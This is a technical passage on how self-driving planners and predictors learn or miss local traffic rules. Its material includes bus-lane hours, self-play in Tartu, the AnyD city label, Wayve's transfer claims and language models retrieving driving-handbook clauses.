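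These differences affect how early the planner must act. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and is 20 metres behind a bus when the bus starts to pull out. To stop in that distance, it has to brake at

13.9² / (2 × 20) ≈ 4.8 metres per second squared,

which is uncomfortable for passengers. Gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 32 metres. The planner therefore has to respond to the bus's indicator or closing doors before the bus moves. A predictor trained where drivers rarely let buses out may also underestimate how confidently a German bus driver will pull away.

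Germany also bans overtaking a bus that is approaching its stop with its hazard lights on. Once the bus has stopped, cars may pass it only at walking pace, including oncoming cars on the same carriageway. A camera that sees only one corner of the bus can't distinguish hazard lights, which mean that passengers may be about to cross, from an indicator, which usually means that the bus is about to leave.

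### Bus lanes and the car's own license

In London, a thick white line marks off a bus lane, and a blue sign shows its hours and the vehicles that may use it. Outside those hours, anyone may drive in it. Transport for London's *Bus lanes* warns that the hours can vary along a single road, so a planner can't apply one sign's hours to the whole street.

Buses may use these lanes during the restricted hours, unless the sign limits access to local bus services. Licensed taxis, bicycles and motorcycles may use them only where the sign includes them. Private hire cars, which passengers must book in advance, are not among the permitted vehicles, and TaxiPoint's *KNOW THE RULES* confirms that they may not drive in London's bus lanes. They may cross one to pick up or drop off a passenger at the kerb, but Transport for London requires them to leave it straight away.

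The rule for private hire cars differs elsewhere in England. Kent bars them from all its bus lanes because they would slow the buses down, according to Kent County Council's *Use of bus gates and bus lanes by taxis*. Norfolk lets them use bus lanes if they have a roof light, except where signs exclude them, according to Norfolk County Council's *Authorised vehicles*. A private hire car with a roof light would therefore face a rule shift if it moved from Norfolk to Kent, while a private car without a private hire license would be banned in both counties.

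So the set of lawful moves, which the section on turning on red wrote as L(*s*, *z*), also depends on the class of the ego vehicle, *c*, and the time, *t*:

L(*s*, *z*, *c*, *t*).

Despite their name, the London robotaxis of Wayve and Uber are private hire cars rather than taxis, so they must keep out of bus lanes during the restricted hours, except to reach the kerb. Popa notes that the human driver on board is legally responsible for the car even while the software is driving. An operator that later moves to the separate driverless permit will have to check what that permit allows.

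The license also affects which recordings are suitable for training. A planner cloned from the drivers of London's black cabs, which are licensed taxis, would learn to drive the length of a bus lane at 8:30 in the morning. Doing the same in a private hire robotaxi would be an offense. If a developer pooled recordings of black cabs and private hire cars without labeling them, the planner would learn an average of the two behaviors, as it would from unlabeled recordings from different jurisdictions.

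A predictor also needs the class of every other vehicle. A black cab approaching an active bus lane may well move into it, while a private hire car will probably stay out until it nears its pick-up point.

### What the input has to include

The rules above call for several kinds of information that a basic lane graph and list of road users don't provide:

| Rule | Information the planner needs |
|---|---|
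| London bus lane | Lane type, signed hours and permitted vehicles, current day and time, its own license |
| Stopping at a kerb beside a bus lane | All of the above, plus the pick-up or drop-off point |
| Tram stop in Melbourne | Which vehicle is a tram, whether its doors are open, whether there is a safety zone |
| Tram stop in Germany | Which vehicle is a tram, whether passengers are getting on or off |
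| Bus leaving a stop | Which vehicle is a scheduled bus, its indicator, the marked stop |
| Hook turn | The sign, the permitted path, the signal for the cross street |

Maps in the main public research datasets include little information about tram and bus priority. Argoverse 2, a prediction dataset recorded in six American cities, labels each lane segment as vehicle, bike or bus, but doesn't record a bus lane's hours or which other vehicles may use it. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has lane types for freeways, surface streets and bike lanes, but none for bus lanes. nuPlan's public software has map layers for lanes, junctions, stop lines and crosswalks, but none for bus lanes. None of the three has a type for tram tracks. The map features that Waymo lists for its related Perception dataset don't include bus lanes or tram tracks either.

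The labels for road users have similar gaps. Argoverse 2 labels buses separately, while nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset put them in a general vehicle class. A developer can add the missing information, but a model trained on the published fields alone doesn't receive it.

When a model's input omits a fact that distinguishes two lanes, the model can tell them apart only if something else in the input correlates with that fact. For example, a vehicle 12 metres long is often a bus, and an empty kerb lane beside a long queue is often a bus lane in force.

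These correlates can fail. A 12-metre vehicle may be a lorry, which has no right to pull out in front of other traffic. An empty kerb lane may be an ordinary lane with little traffic. If the model has learned that a lane is open whenever other cars are using it, it will wrongly treat a bus lane with a line of black cabs in it as open to a private hire robotaxi.

### A lane in force from 7 to 10

In a hypothetical example, a bus lane is closed to private cars from 7 to 10 in the morning. When the lane is open to them, 60% of drivers use it. The rest stay out, perhaps because they haven't read the sign. When it is closed, 2% still use it.

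A developer records 1,000 cars on this street, mostly around midday, so only 50 of them pass during the restricted hours. The recordings are accurate, but the model's input includes neither the clock nor the lane's hours. The model learns to enter the lane with a probability of

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.571.

If more than about 83% of the recordings come from the open hours, a planner that takes the more probable action will enter the lane every time, including at 8 a.m. The lane is open 21 hours a day, or 87.5% of the time, so even a planner trained on recordings spread evenly around the clock would treat it as always open.

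Average loss gives the developer little warning. Calculated as for turning on red, the information that the model lacks is

h(0.571) − [0.95 × h(0.60) + 0.05 × h(0.02)] ≈ 0.06 bit

per example, compared with 0.54 bit in the earlier example. The loss is small because the restricted hours make up so little of the data. If the test recordings also come mostly from midday, the planner can score well and still break the law every morning.

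The developer could give the two periods equal weight in training, but that only replaces one error with another:

| Training | Probability of entering at 8 a.m. | Probability of entering at noon |
|---|---|---|
| No clock or hours | 57% | 57% |
| No clock or hours, periods weighted equally | 31% | 31% |
| Whether the lane is in force is part of the input | 2% | 60% |

With equal weights, a planner that takes the more probable action stays out of the lane all day. This is lawful, but the planner doesn't use the lane during the 21 hours when it is allowed to.

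Giving the model the time of day helps on this street but doesn't solve the problem elsewhere. A model could learn that bus lanes are closed to cars from 7 to 10 in the morning and then enter one that is restricted from 4 to 7 in the afternoon. If the training data had no morning recordings, it would include no restricted hours on this street, so the model would have to extrapolate to them. The same applies to the day of the week if every recording comes from a weekend.

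A more reliable approach is to have ordinary software compare the clock with the signed hours and give the model a single value, "in force" or "not in force". The model can then learn the distinction from examples of every timed lane, whatever the lane's hours. The software needs the correct hours for each stretch of road, from a map or from the sign itself. The planner would still give illegal entry a 2% probability, copied from drivers who broke the rule, so the developer has to remove illegal entry from the planner's options, as with illegal turns on red.

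A planner without a clock can partly infer the time from camera images, for example from the angle of the sun. But at 7 a.m. London is light in June and dark in December, so a planner that relied on daylight could learn the correct hours in one season and get them wrong in another.

### Tesla's driver assistance in China

Tesla expected bus lanes to be a problem for Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, in China. In January 2025, before the launch there, Elon Musk told investors that bus lanes were among the biggest challenges because the permitted hours vary and a driver who enters at the wrong time gets "an automatic ticket instantly". His remark does not report an actual violation by the software.

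Musk said China would not let Tesla send video from its cars abroad, and the American government would not let the company train the software in China (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*). He said Tesla therefore trained on videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet. Such a video may show a car in a bus lane, but without a reliable date and time it can't teach a model when the lane is open.

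Owners in China began testing the software in February, and some live-streamed their tests. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reported that several had received tickets, including one driver with seven. The Australian site CarsGuide said one owner had reportedly received seven fines on a single trip, which may be the same case. The offences it mentioned were driving in bike lanes and making illegal U-turns.

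These reports come from owners' posts about their own cars, so they don't establish how often the software broke a rule. People are more likely to share a dramatic run of fines than an uneventful journey. A ticket doesn't by itself prove that the software was steering, and software that drives into a bike lane may have misidentified the markings rather than applied the wrong rule. Properly documenting a bus-lane violation would require the time and place of the offence, the lane's hours, and a log showing that the software was in control. No published case from this launch seems to meet that standard.

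The pause of Tesla's free trial in March is better documented. Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025) reported that the company had planned to run the trial from March 17 to April 16, but soon paused it and said it would release the feature after completing regulatory approval. China's industry ministry had introduced an approval requirement for such software updates in late February. Reuters did not link the pause to traffic fines, although CarsGuide mentioned the fines and the end of the trial together.

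The software later returned under a new name. In February 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that owners were still sharing tickets, now for straddling lanes, running red lights and entering bicycle lanes. The report is again weak evidence, and it does not list any bus-lane offences.

Automatic enforcement may make the same mistakes more visible in China than elsewhere. Ma and colleagues include bus lanes among the rules whose enforcement and driver compliance differ between countries. A planner that illegally enters bus lanes at the same rate in two cities could get many tickets in one and almost none in the other, so the number of fines is a poor way to compare its compliance between countries.

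## How models pick up local rules from data

The models described so far learn from recordings or practice without being given the text of the traffic code, so a model that obeys a local rule must be relying on some other cue. For example, one planner might wait at a red light in the Bronx because its input includes the city's name, and another because the cars around it are waiting. Both would pass a test in daytime traffic, but on an empty street at night the first will still wait and the second may not.

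### Five places a rule can reside

Suppose a planner wants to turn right at a red light in the Bronx, at a junction with no sign about the turn, and correctly waits. The rule could come from the lane graph, from something visible, from the behavior of nearby drivers, from a location input, or from a fixed habit in the network's weights. A developer can check each possibility in simulation by changing one thing, holding the rest of the scene fixed, and watching the action. For a cue *k*, the quantity to measure is

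effect of *k* = π(turn | *s*, *k* = Yonkers) − π(turn | *s*, *k* = Bronx),

where *s* is everything else in the scene.

A lane graph can encode some traffic rules directly. Its lane directions show which side of the road traffic uses, and its connections show which turns a driver may make from each lane, including hook turns in Melbourne. A developer can test whether a planner uses the lane directions by reversing them in the map of an empty street and checking whether the car changes sides. Most lane graphs have no information about turning on red, so a planner is unlikely to learn the Bronx's rule on it from the map.

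Visible cues include signs that state a rule, such as Germany's green-arrow plate, and features that merely tend to occur where the rule applies, such as the design of street-name signs or the color of taxis. Editing the image can show which cues a planner uses. For example, New York City generally bans right turns on red, but neighboring Yonkers generally allows them. If the planner starts turning on red when ordinary cars replace the taxis in a New York City image, it was using the taxis to recognize the city, and it would probably wait unnecessarily behind a New York City taxi in Yonkers.

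To test the effect of nearby drivers' behavior, the developer scripts another car at the junction to turn on red in one run and wait in the next. To test the effect of a location input, such as coordinates or a city label, the developer changes the input and leaves the picture unchanged.

If none of these changes has any effect, the remaining explanation is a fixed habit. The planner would then wait at red lights everywhere, and it is right in the Bronx only because its training data came from places with the same rule. If it still waited in Yonkers, with every cue correct for Yonkers, that would confirm the habit. The Boston clone in Wang and colleagues' experiments showed similar behavior when it drifted to the right in Singapore, although its input probably included the direction of each lane.

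These tests can mislead when cues are redundant. If a planner's input includes both the city label and local taxis, and either is enough to make it wait, removing only one doesn't change its behavior, so both appear to be unused. The developer has to remove them together as well as separately. Testing every combination of five cues requires 2⁵ = 32 versions of the scene.

Removing a cue can also produce an input unlike anything in training. A grey patch where a sign used to be in a camera image may change the planner's output for reasons unrelated to the sign, so it is better to swap in a different real sign of the same size. The test also needs a scene in which the rule determines the action. If a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, the planner will wait regardless of the label.

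### Inferring the rule from other drivers

The behavior of nearby drivers can reveal a lot about local rules. In the invented example used earlier, drivers turn on red in 80% of eligible cases in Place A and 2% in Place B. Half the data come from each place, so a model with no cue about which place it is in turns 41% of the time.

Now suppose that the model's input includes one neighbor, a driver on another approach who also faces a red light, wants to turn right, has a clear way, and waits. Such a driver waits 20% of the time in Place A and 98% of the time in Place B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being in Place B, where there is a ban, becomes

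0.98 / (0.98 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83,

and the model's own turning rate falls to

0.17 × 0.80 + 0.83 × 0.02 ≈ 0.15.

The pooled policy learns this calculation from the data, so nobody has to program it. When the input includes a neighbor who waits, most of the matching recordings come from Place B, and the policy shifts toward the driving recorded there.

| Neighbors with a clear chance to turn | Probability of a ban | Model's turning rate |
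|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 41% |
| One waits | 83% | 15% |
| Two wait | 96% | 5% |
| One turns | 2% | 78% |
| Two wait and one turns | 38% | 51% |

On average, one such neighbor supplies about 0.30 of the 0.54 bit the model lacks, nearly as much as the signal housing that indicated the right place 90% of the time.

The table also shows how fragile the method is. Each driver who waits multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.98/0.20, or about 5, while each driver who turns divides them by 0.80/0.02, or 40. A single illegal turn in Place B therefore outweighs two drivers who waited, and a planner that takes the more probable action will turn on red too. If several cars in a fleet run the same planner, the first one's illegal turn becomes evidence for the next that turning is allowed.

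On an empty road, the planner has no evidence of which place it is in, so it relies on the mix of places in its training data. Suppose 70% of the examples came from Place A instead of half. With nobody else at the junction, the model gives turning a probability of 57%, so a planner that takes the more probable action turns illegally in Place B. One waiting neighbor reduces the probability to 27%, and the planner waits. Because this planner would break the law only when alone, tests in busy traffic would never reveal the error.

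In practice a waiting neighbor is also weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the model often can't tell whether that driver wanted to turn. Suppose only 30% of drivers at the front of the right-hand lane want to turn right, and their indicators are missing from the data, as they are from most of the roundabout recordings described earlier. A stationary car is then likely in both places:

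Place A: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76
Place B: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99.

The model's turning rate falls only from 41% to 36%. Missing indicators weaken the evidence for a ban but not the evidence against it, because a neighboring driver who turns is still 40 times as likely in Place A. A short input history has a similar effect, because the model cannot distinguish a driver who passed up a gap five seconds ago from any other stationary car.

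Inferring local rules from nearby drivers suits a predictor better than a planner. Seeing a driver turn illegally at a junction helps a predictor anticipate what other drivers will do there, but it could lead a planner to make the same illegal turn.

### What emerged from self-play in Tartu

Self-play makes it easier to see where rules come from, because the policy has no human recordings to copy. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they eventually want to run the policies on a real car. The map covers 436 km of lanes, and each training episode places 32 simulated road users in a square 200 metres across. The smaller obstacles include pedestrians who follow fixed paths and never react to cars.

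The reward covers some traffic rules directly. A car loses points for crossing the line at a red light and for pointing against its lane, and gains points for staying near the lane's center and reaching waypoints along a legal route. No term mentions turning lanes, stop lines or giving way to pedestrians. Sisask and colleagues then built test scenes for those three rules and assessed by hand what their better policy, a small Transformer network, did in each:

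| Rule | Scenes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | 128 | 1 failure |
| Side road gives way at a stop line | 63 | The side road gave way in 41% |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| Give way to a pedestrian who is crossing | 64 | Gave way in 85%, mostly by passing behind |

The model learned to turn from the correct lane almost perfectly, even though every car in those scenes started in the wrong lane. It usually changed lanes straight away for right turns, but for left turns it often waited until one to three seconds before the turn. Plausibly, the other rewards already favor the correct lane, since a car that turns from the wrong one has to cut across other lanes and risks a collision. Sisask and colleagues did not test this by removing any of those rewards.

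The model did not learn who has priority at stop lines. In each of 63 scenes, one car approached on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither slowed down. The map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs, so Sisask and colleagues treated every line as a yield sign, which is much more common in Tartu. No cars collided, but the main-road car gave way more often than the side-road car. The side-road car correctly gave way in 41% of scenes, which is within the range expected by chance.

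They then hid the stop lines and ran the scenes again. The order changed in only one scene, where the side-road car had gone first and now gave way. In the other scenes, the order must have depended on something else, perhaps the cars' speeds or the shape of the junction.

This is because two copies of a policy that meet at a junction earn about the same total reward whichever goes first, as long as they agree, so any shared convention will do. The choice of which side of the road to drive on is similar, except that the lane directions favor the legal side. At a junction, the policies could use the stop line, speed or distance to decide who goes first, and the reward doesn't favor using the stop line.

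The same policy could be dangerous among human drivers. A driver on Tartu's main road expects cars on the side road to wait, and a car that goes first because the geometry favors it would pull out in front of that driver. When Sisask and colleagues tested the policy among other simulated cars in CARLA, two of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

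Some of the 63 scenes were at roundabouts, but the study does not count them separately. It also does not test Tartu's residential junctions where priority to the right applies, so it leaves open whether self-play ever produces a default priority rule. Given the argument about the reward, self-play probably would not do so reliably, because priority to the right and priority to the left avoid collisions equally well.

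The crosswalk results fit a policy that has learned to avoid hitting pedestrians without learning that they have priority. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of scenes, drove across in front of the person in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%. The policy's input distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles only by size and speed. When a pedestrian was waiting, the car stopped in 39% of cases. Placing the same pedestrian at a kerb with no crosswalk would show whether the marking affects how often the car stops.

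### Rules in the reward

A policy trained with a red-light penalty in its reward learned to avoid only what the penalty covered. The penalty applied when a car touched the red stop line, which spans only the lane entering the junction. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of the policy's red-light violations in CARLA. About 84% occurred because CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the remaining 16%, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

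The stop signs in CARLA amount to a small rule shift. A line that meant "yield" in Tartu meant "stop" in CARLA, and nothing in the policy's input marked the change. Of the 117 stop-sign violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, 62% happened when there was no vehicle the policy had to yield to, so driving on would have been lawful at a yield line. In another 24%, the car stopped for other traffic, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

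It is unclear whether a larger model would have done better. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system whose approach Sisask and colleagues followed, has about ten times as many parameters and committed almost no stop-sign violations on the same CARLA routes. But Sisask and colleagues found conflicting statements in the Gigaflow paper about whether the reward covered stop lines, so size and reward may both have contributed to the better result.

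The Tartu policy did use the penalty weights it received as input, which are drawn at random for each simulated car. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 1 − 0.9² = 19% of pairs of cars include at least one such car. The network evidently used the weight because it affected the car's reward, which the stop line did not.

To teach a policy local rules, a developer could have the simulator penalize turning on red in half of the training episodes and add an input that indicates whether the penalty applies. Using the input would then increase the policy's reward, and the developer could test directly whether the policy uses it by switching it.

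### AnyD, a model with a city label

*Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents AnyD, a behavior-cloning model with an explicit location input. AnyD receives one image from a front camera, the car's speed, a command (left, forward or right) and the name of the city. It outputs five points along the path for the next 2.5 seconds.

The model uses the city label to change how much weight it gives to different image features. An image network produces 512 feature maps, each of which responds to a visual pattern. The city label selects a row of 512 learned numbers, and an attention module combines that row with a summary of the image. The module has three parallel heads, each of which produces a weight for every feature map. The model then adds the three sets of weights together in proportions that it also computes. A pattern that matters more in Singapore than in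 Boston can therefore have a larger influence on the path in Singapore.

The training loss has three terms:

L = L_BC + 0.001 × L_command + 0.0001 × L_city.

L_BC is ordinary behavior cloning, measured by the distance between the predicted and human paths. The other two are contrastive losses, which train a model by comparing a correct example with incorrect ones. L_command uses the fact that the model predicts a path for every command, although only one command was given. If *d_c* is the distance between the predicted path for command *c* and the human path, and *c** is the command that was given, the loss for one example is

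−log [ exp(−*d_c**/τ) / Σ_c exp(−*d_c*/τ) ],

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates the paths. The loss is small when the path for the correct command is much closer to the human's than the others are. This gives the model some practice with turns, which are rare in the data.

L_city makes the three heads' proportions similar for images from the same city and different for images from different cities. The loss does not depend on the cities' traffic laws, so it separates Palo Alto from Mountain View, neighboring cities under the same California vehicle code, just as it separates Boston from Singapore.

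Zhu and colleagues combined three public datasets, Argoverse 2, nuScenes and Waymo's Perception dataset, to get about 245,000 training samples from ten American cities and Singapore. Their planner had an average error of 1.16 metres without the city label and 1.14 with the label appended to the image features. The attention module reduced the error to 1.09 metres, and the two contrastive losses reduced it to 1.05, about 9% lower than without the label.

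It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from knowing the city. With a single head, the attention module had an error of 1.20 metres, worse than the planner with no label, so the extra capacity of three heads seems to matter. The ablations don't include the obvious control, which is the same three heads with the city labels shuffled.

Nor do the gains concentrate where local rules matter most. Zhu and colleagues break the average error down by situation:

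| Situation | Without city label (m) | AnyD (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Stop signs | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Uncontrolled intersections | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Right turns | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| Highways | 7.66 | 1.37 |

The largest gain by far is on highways. In Singapore, the only city with left-hand traffic, the error fell from 1.10 to 1.03 metres. TCP, an older model with no location input, had an error of 1.01 metres there. A camera image usually shows which side the traffic is on, so the location label may add little.

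Dividing Miami into three districts by traffic pattern had a much larger effect, reducing the error there from 1.60 to 1.11 metres. The beach and downtown have the same traffic code. A location input can therefore improve predictions considerably by indicating typical speeds and road layouts, even if the model learns no local rule.

Zhu and colleagues open their paper by contrasting the rules for turning on red in San Francisco and New York City, but their data doesn't include New York. All ten American cities in the data are in places that allowed the turn by default, and Singapore forbids it. A label could therefore separate the two rules only by separating Singapore from everywhere else in the data, and Singapore also differs in which side of the road people drive on, its streets and its vegetation.

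They did run half of a swap test, giving the model the same image with the Boston label and then the Singapore label, and plotting where the most heavily weighted head focused. It focused more on the middle and right of the image with the Boston label, and more on the left with the Singapore label. This shows that the label affects the model's internal processing, and they link the difference to driving on the left in Singapore. But they don't report whether the predicted path changed. Comparing the two paths at a junction would have completed the test.

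AnyD was tested in closed loop in three CARLA towns. One was modified to have left-hand traffic, and another to have more aggressive drivers and pedestrians. AnyD completed 36% of routes successfully, compared with 29% for an older planner without the label. Each town had only one driving style, so a model could have recognized the town from its buildings and inferred the style from that. Running each town with both left-hand and right-hand traffic would have separated the effect of the rule from that of the scenery.

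AnyD learns each city's row of numbers by training on that city, so it has no useful row for a new one. When Zhu and colleagues added Guangzhou, they had to train further on local recordings. Afterward, AnyD's error in the original 11 cities stayed almost the same, at 1.04 metres, while the error of a planner without the label rose from 1.24 to 1.33 metres. The label seems to help a model add a city without getting worse in the old ones.

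A label for the jurisdiction would transfer more easily than a label for the city. A model trained in Yonkers could use the same label value in Buffalo, and a developer who knew that a new city allowed turning on red could choose the value without recording any drives there. Zhu and colleagues mention explicit specifications of local traffic rules as a direction for later work.

### Wayve's results in new countries

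Wayve, whose supervised cars carry Uber passengers in London, has tested one driving model in more places than any of the academic studies cover. It has published figures on how quickly the model adapts to a new country. These figures are the company's own claims, relayed mostly by trade publications, and they don't separate the effect of traffic rules from that of roads, signs and weather.

Wayve expanded from Britain to the United States in October 2024. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reported that the company's model approached its British performance after training on 500 hours of American driving, collected in eight weeks. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the model performed poorly before any American training, improved fivefold after the first 100 hours, and reached a "40X improvement" after another 400.

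Neither report names the metric. The fortyfold gain could be measured from the start, which would mean the last 400 hours improved the model eightfold, or from the 100-hour mark, which would make the total gain two hundredfold.

The training data included local rules. Wayve tested the model on four-way stops and right turns on red, and EV Magazine reported that pass rates rose significantly as the training data grew from 10 to 500 hours, but it did not explain what counted as a pass. If the car passes by stopping and then turning on red, a model that does this at every red light could score well. The test would also need junctions where the car should wait, such as those with a "No Turn on Red" sign and, ideally, some in New York City.

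James reported that a model trained on British, American and German data did better in every region than one trained only on local data. The pooled policy, which is wrong wherever rules differ, could still score better overall because local rules decide the action in only a small part of driving, and better general skill could easily outweigh a few more illegal turns. The model may also recognize the country from its camera images.

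In June 2025 Wayve reported a tour of 90 cities in 90 days, with over 10,000 hours of supervised driving. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a single model with no detailed maps, no retraining for any region and no "region-specific logic". Without such maps, the model can't get local rules from a lane graph. The remaining sources are visible cues, other drivers, habits and possibly location, since Wayve doesn't specify whether the model receives the car's coordinates.

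Most of the 90 cities were not examples of zero-shot transfer as defined here. In 62% of them, Wayve had never tested its system before, but only 14%, about 13 cities, were absent from the training data. Wayve's own fleets had collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so a new city often had a traffic code that the model had already encountered. Wayve does not report how many traffic violations occurred or how often the supervising drivers took over.

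Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in the company, later reported more than 500 cities and defined "zero-shot" as driving without fine-tuning for that city. Under that definition, driving in a city can count as zero-shot even if the model trained on recordings from there.

UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* reports that Wayve's car drove in Japan on the company's first day there, and that its score on an internal metric doubled within a month. According to EVMagz, local recordings made up only 1% of the data at that stage. Japan was probably an easier move for a British company than the United States, because Britain and Japan both drive on the left and neither allows turns on red by default.

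Wayve reported that its model, by then trained on British and American data, performed three times as well when it first drove in Germany as when it first drove in the United States. It had already learned to drive on the right, which could account for much of the improvement.

In the British and American data, the side of the road almost perfectly predicts the red-light rule. Drivers who keep left wait for green, while drivers who keep right may turn right on red after stopping. A model that had learned this association would turn right on red in Stuttgart, where traffic also keeps right but the law normally forbids the turn. Wayve could have tested for this at a few dozen German junctions before adding any German data, but the published figures give only overall performance.

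## Giving the model the rule as text or logic

A developer whose model turns right on red in Stuttgart could train it on German recordings until it stops, or could give it the German rule. Giving it the rule works only if the law is written down, the system can find the clause that applies at a given junction, and it can turn that clause into a maneuver. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the car would follow the local rule in about 0.9³ = 73% of cases.

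The rule can be ordinary text, which a language model interprets on the road, or a logical formula, which an engineer writes in advance.

### Is the law written down?

Most of it is. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, took rules from the official driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries and used a language model, with human checks, to split them into single instructions. (This is a different Ma from the lead author of GEODRIVE-BENCH.)

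A written rule may not be in force, as with the ban on turning on red in Washington, D.C. Official guidance also mixes law with advice. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) translates 14 rules from Britain's Highway Code into logic. They include a legal duty, marked by the word "MUST", to give way to main-road traffic when emerging across broken white lines, and advice to look all around before emerging. That advice has no obvious meaning for a car whose sensors cover every direction at once.

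Many systems use a summary of the law, which can leave out part of it. For GEODRIVE-BENCH, Ma and colleagues compiled a 20-section handbook for each country, drawing partly on Wikipedia. The British handbook tells drivers in built-up areas to give priority to buses signalling to pull away, but omits the Highway Code's condition that this must be safe. The American one accurately describes turning on red as generally permitted but dependent on state and city, which doesn't tell a model whether it may do so in the Bronx. The first 18 sections of the Japanese one give no rule for who goes first at an unsigned junction, and the last two cover road markings and tolls. Ma and colleagues also wrote the benchmark's answers from these handbooks, so a model's score can't reveal such gaps.

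Even a perfect text is not enough for a predictor, which still needs recordings to forecast how often drivers break the rule.

### Can a system find the clause that applies?

Li and colleagues built an early system for this in 2024, the Large Language Driving Assistant (LLaDA). It works in three steps:

1. A human driver or an existing planner supplies an initial plan in words, such as "turn right". A person or a vision-language model adds a description of the scene and of anything unexpected, such as a honk from another car.
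2. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, produces one or two keywords from this information. A text search then pulls the paragraphs that contain them from the local driver's handbook.
3. GPT-4 receives the plan, the situation and those paragraphs, and writes a revised plan.

In one example, a driver from San Francisco plans to turn right on red in New York City. The revised plan is to wait unless a sign permits the turn. For a New Yorker driving in San Francisco, the revised plan is to stop, yield to pedestrians, and turn if no sign forbids it. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 could not give accurate local instructions without the handbook, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

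Keyword search can miss relevant rules. A search for "yield" misses a paragraph that uses only "give way", and the clause that suspended the D.C. ban until the city funded it might contain neither "right turn" nor "red". Default rules are especially hard to find this way because they apply when something is absent, and scene descriptions seldom mention what is absent.

One way to avoid the search is to give the model the whole handbook. Ma and colleagues tried this on GEODRIVE-BENCH, which has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes in China, Japan, Singapore, Britain, India and the United States. The questions cover perception, prediction, planning and "region", a category about local rules that the picture need not show. The table compares two vision-language models when they received only the relevant clause and when they received the handbook:

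| Task | InternVL3-8B, one clause | InternVL3-8B, handbook | Qwen3-VL-8B, one clause | Qwen3-VL-8B, handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 88.3% | 88.3% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Prediction | 75.8% | 73.3% | 78.6% | 49.5% |
| Planning | 81.2% | 82.7% | 83.3% | 51.5% |
| Region | 61.2% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 51.8% |

InternVL3-8B did about equally well either way, so a fairly small model can find a clause in a 20-section document. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 30 points on prediction and planning. One possible cause is the 512-token limit on each answer (tokens are word pieces), which could cut the model off before it gives its choice.

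According to the paper's main text, the handbook in this test covered several countries, but according to the appendix, it was the handbook of the country in the picture. If the appendix is right, the models did not have to work out which country's law applied. An actual traffic code is also much longer than these handbooks.

The benchmark never names the country in its prompts, so without a handbook a model has to recognize the country from license plates, signs and vehicles. Ma and colleagues left the name out because a model could otherwise look up the rule by country without any visual reasoning. A car, however, could normally identify the jurisdiction from its satellite position and a map of legal boundaries, even on an empty street at night.

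### Can it turn the clause into a maneuver?

Ma and colleagues tested seven open models in three ways. The model answered directly, reasoned step by step before answering, or reasoned with the relevant clause in its prompt:

| Model | Direct answer | Free reasoning | Reasoning with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 57.4% | 77.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 58.5% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.9% | 54.6% | 76.8% |
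| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 50.5% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.9% | 51.8% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.5% | 47.0% | 63.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2% | 43.2% | 57.1% |

The clause helped every model, while free reasoning hurt all but the two weakest. The largest gains were in Japan, where InternVL3-8B went from 17.6% to 95.8% on perception questions. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was making a consistent mistake without the clause. Ma and colleagues point to Japan's stop sign, an inverted red triangle that resembles a yield sign elsewhere. The models often detected the sign but misinterpreted it.

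They also sorted about 500 wrong answers by hand, from InternVL3-8B and a version they had trained further. The original model had read the scene correctly but lacked or misapplied the local rule in 84% of the sampled errors for Japan, 77% for India and 69% for China. In one example, the model correctly identified Britain, India and China from the pictures but described the school warning sign as a yellow diamond each time.

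These results suggest that missing rules cause many of the errors, but the gain from adding the clause probably overstates how well the models apply it. Each question was written to test the clause in its prompt, so the clause may reveal the answer. When Ma and colleagues removed the picture, InternVL3-8B still scored 65.5% with the clause, more than the 61.0% it scored with the picture and no clause. With neither, it scored 48.5%, nearly twice the rate of guessing. They attribute part of this result to cautious options such as slowing down, which are often correct whatever the scene.

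In another test, Ma and colleagues replaced the correct clause with a clause from the same country's handbook on a different subject. InternVL3-8B's score fell from 88.3% to 62.7% on perception and from 61.2% to 39.8% on region questions. They conclude that the models can't tell whether a rule fits the scene. But weighting the four tasks by their share of the questions gives an overall score of about 57%, almost the same as for free reasoning without any clause, so the irrelevant clause may have been useless rather than misleading.

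A harder test would give the model another country's rule on the same subject. If a car applies the Yonkers rule in the Bronx, the rule fits the scene but permits the wrong move. Many of the benchmark's wrong options are correct in other countries, so such a rule might reduce accuracy much more.

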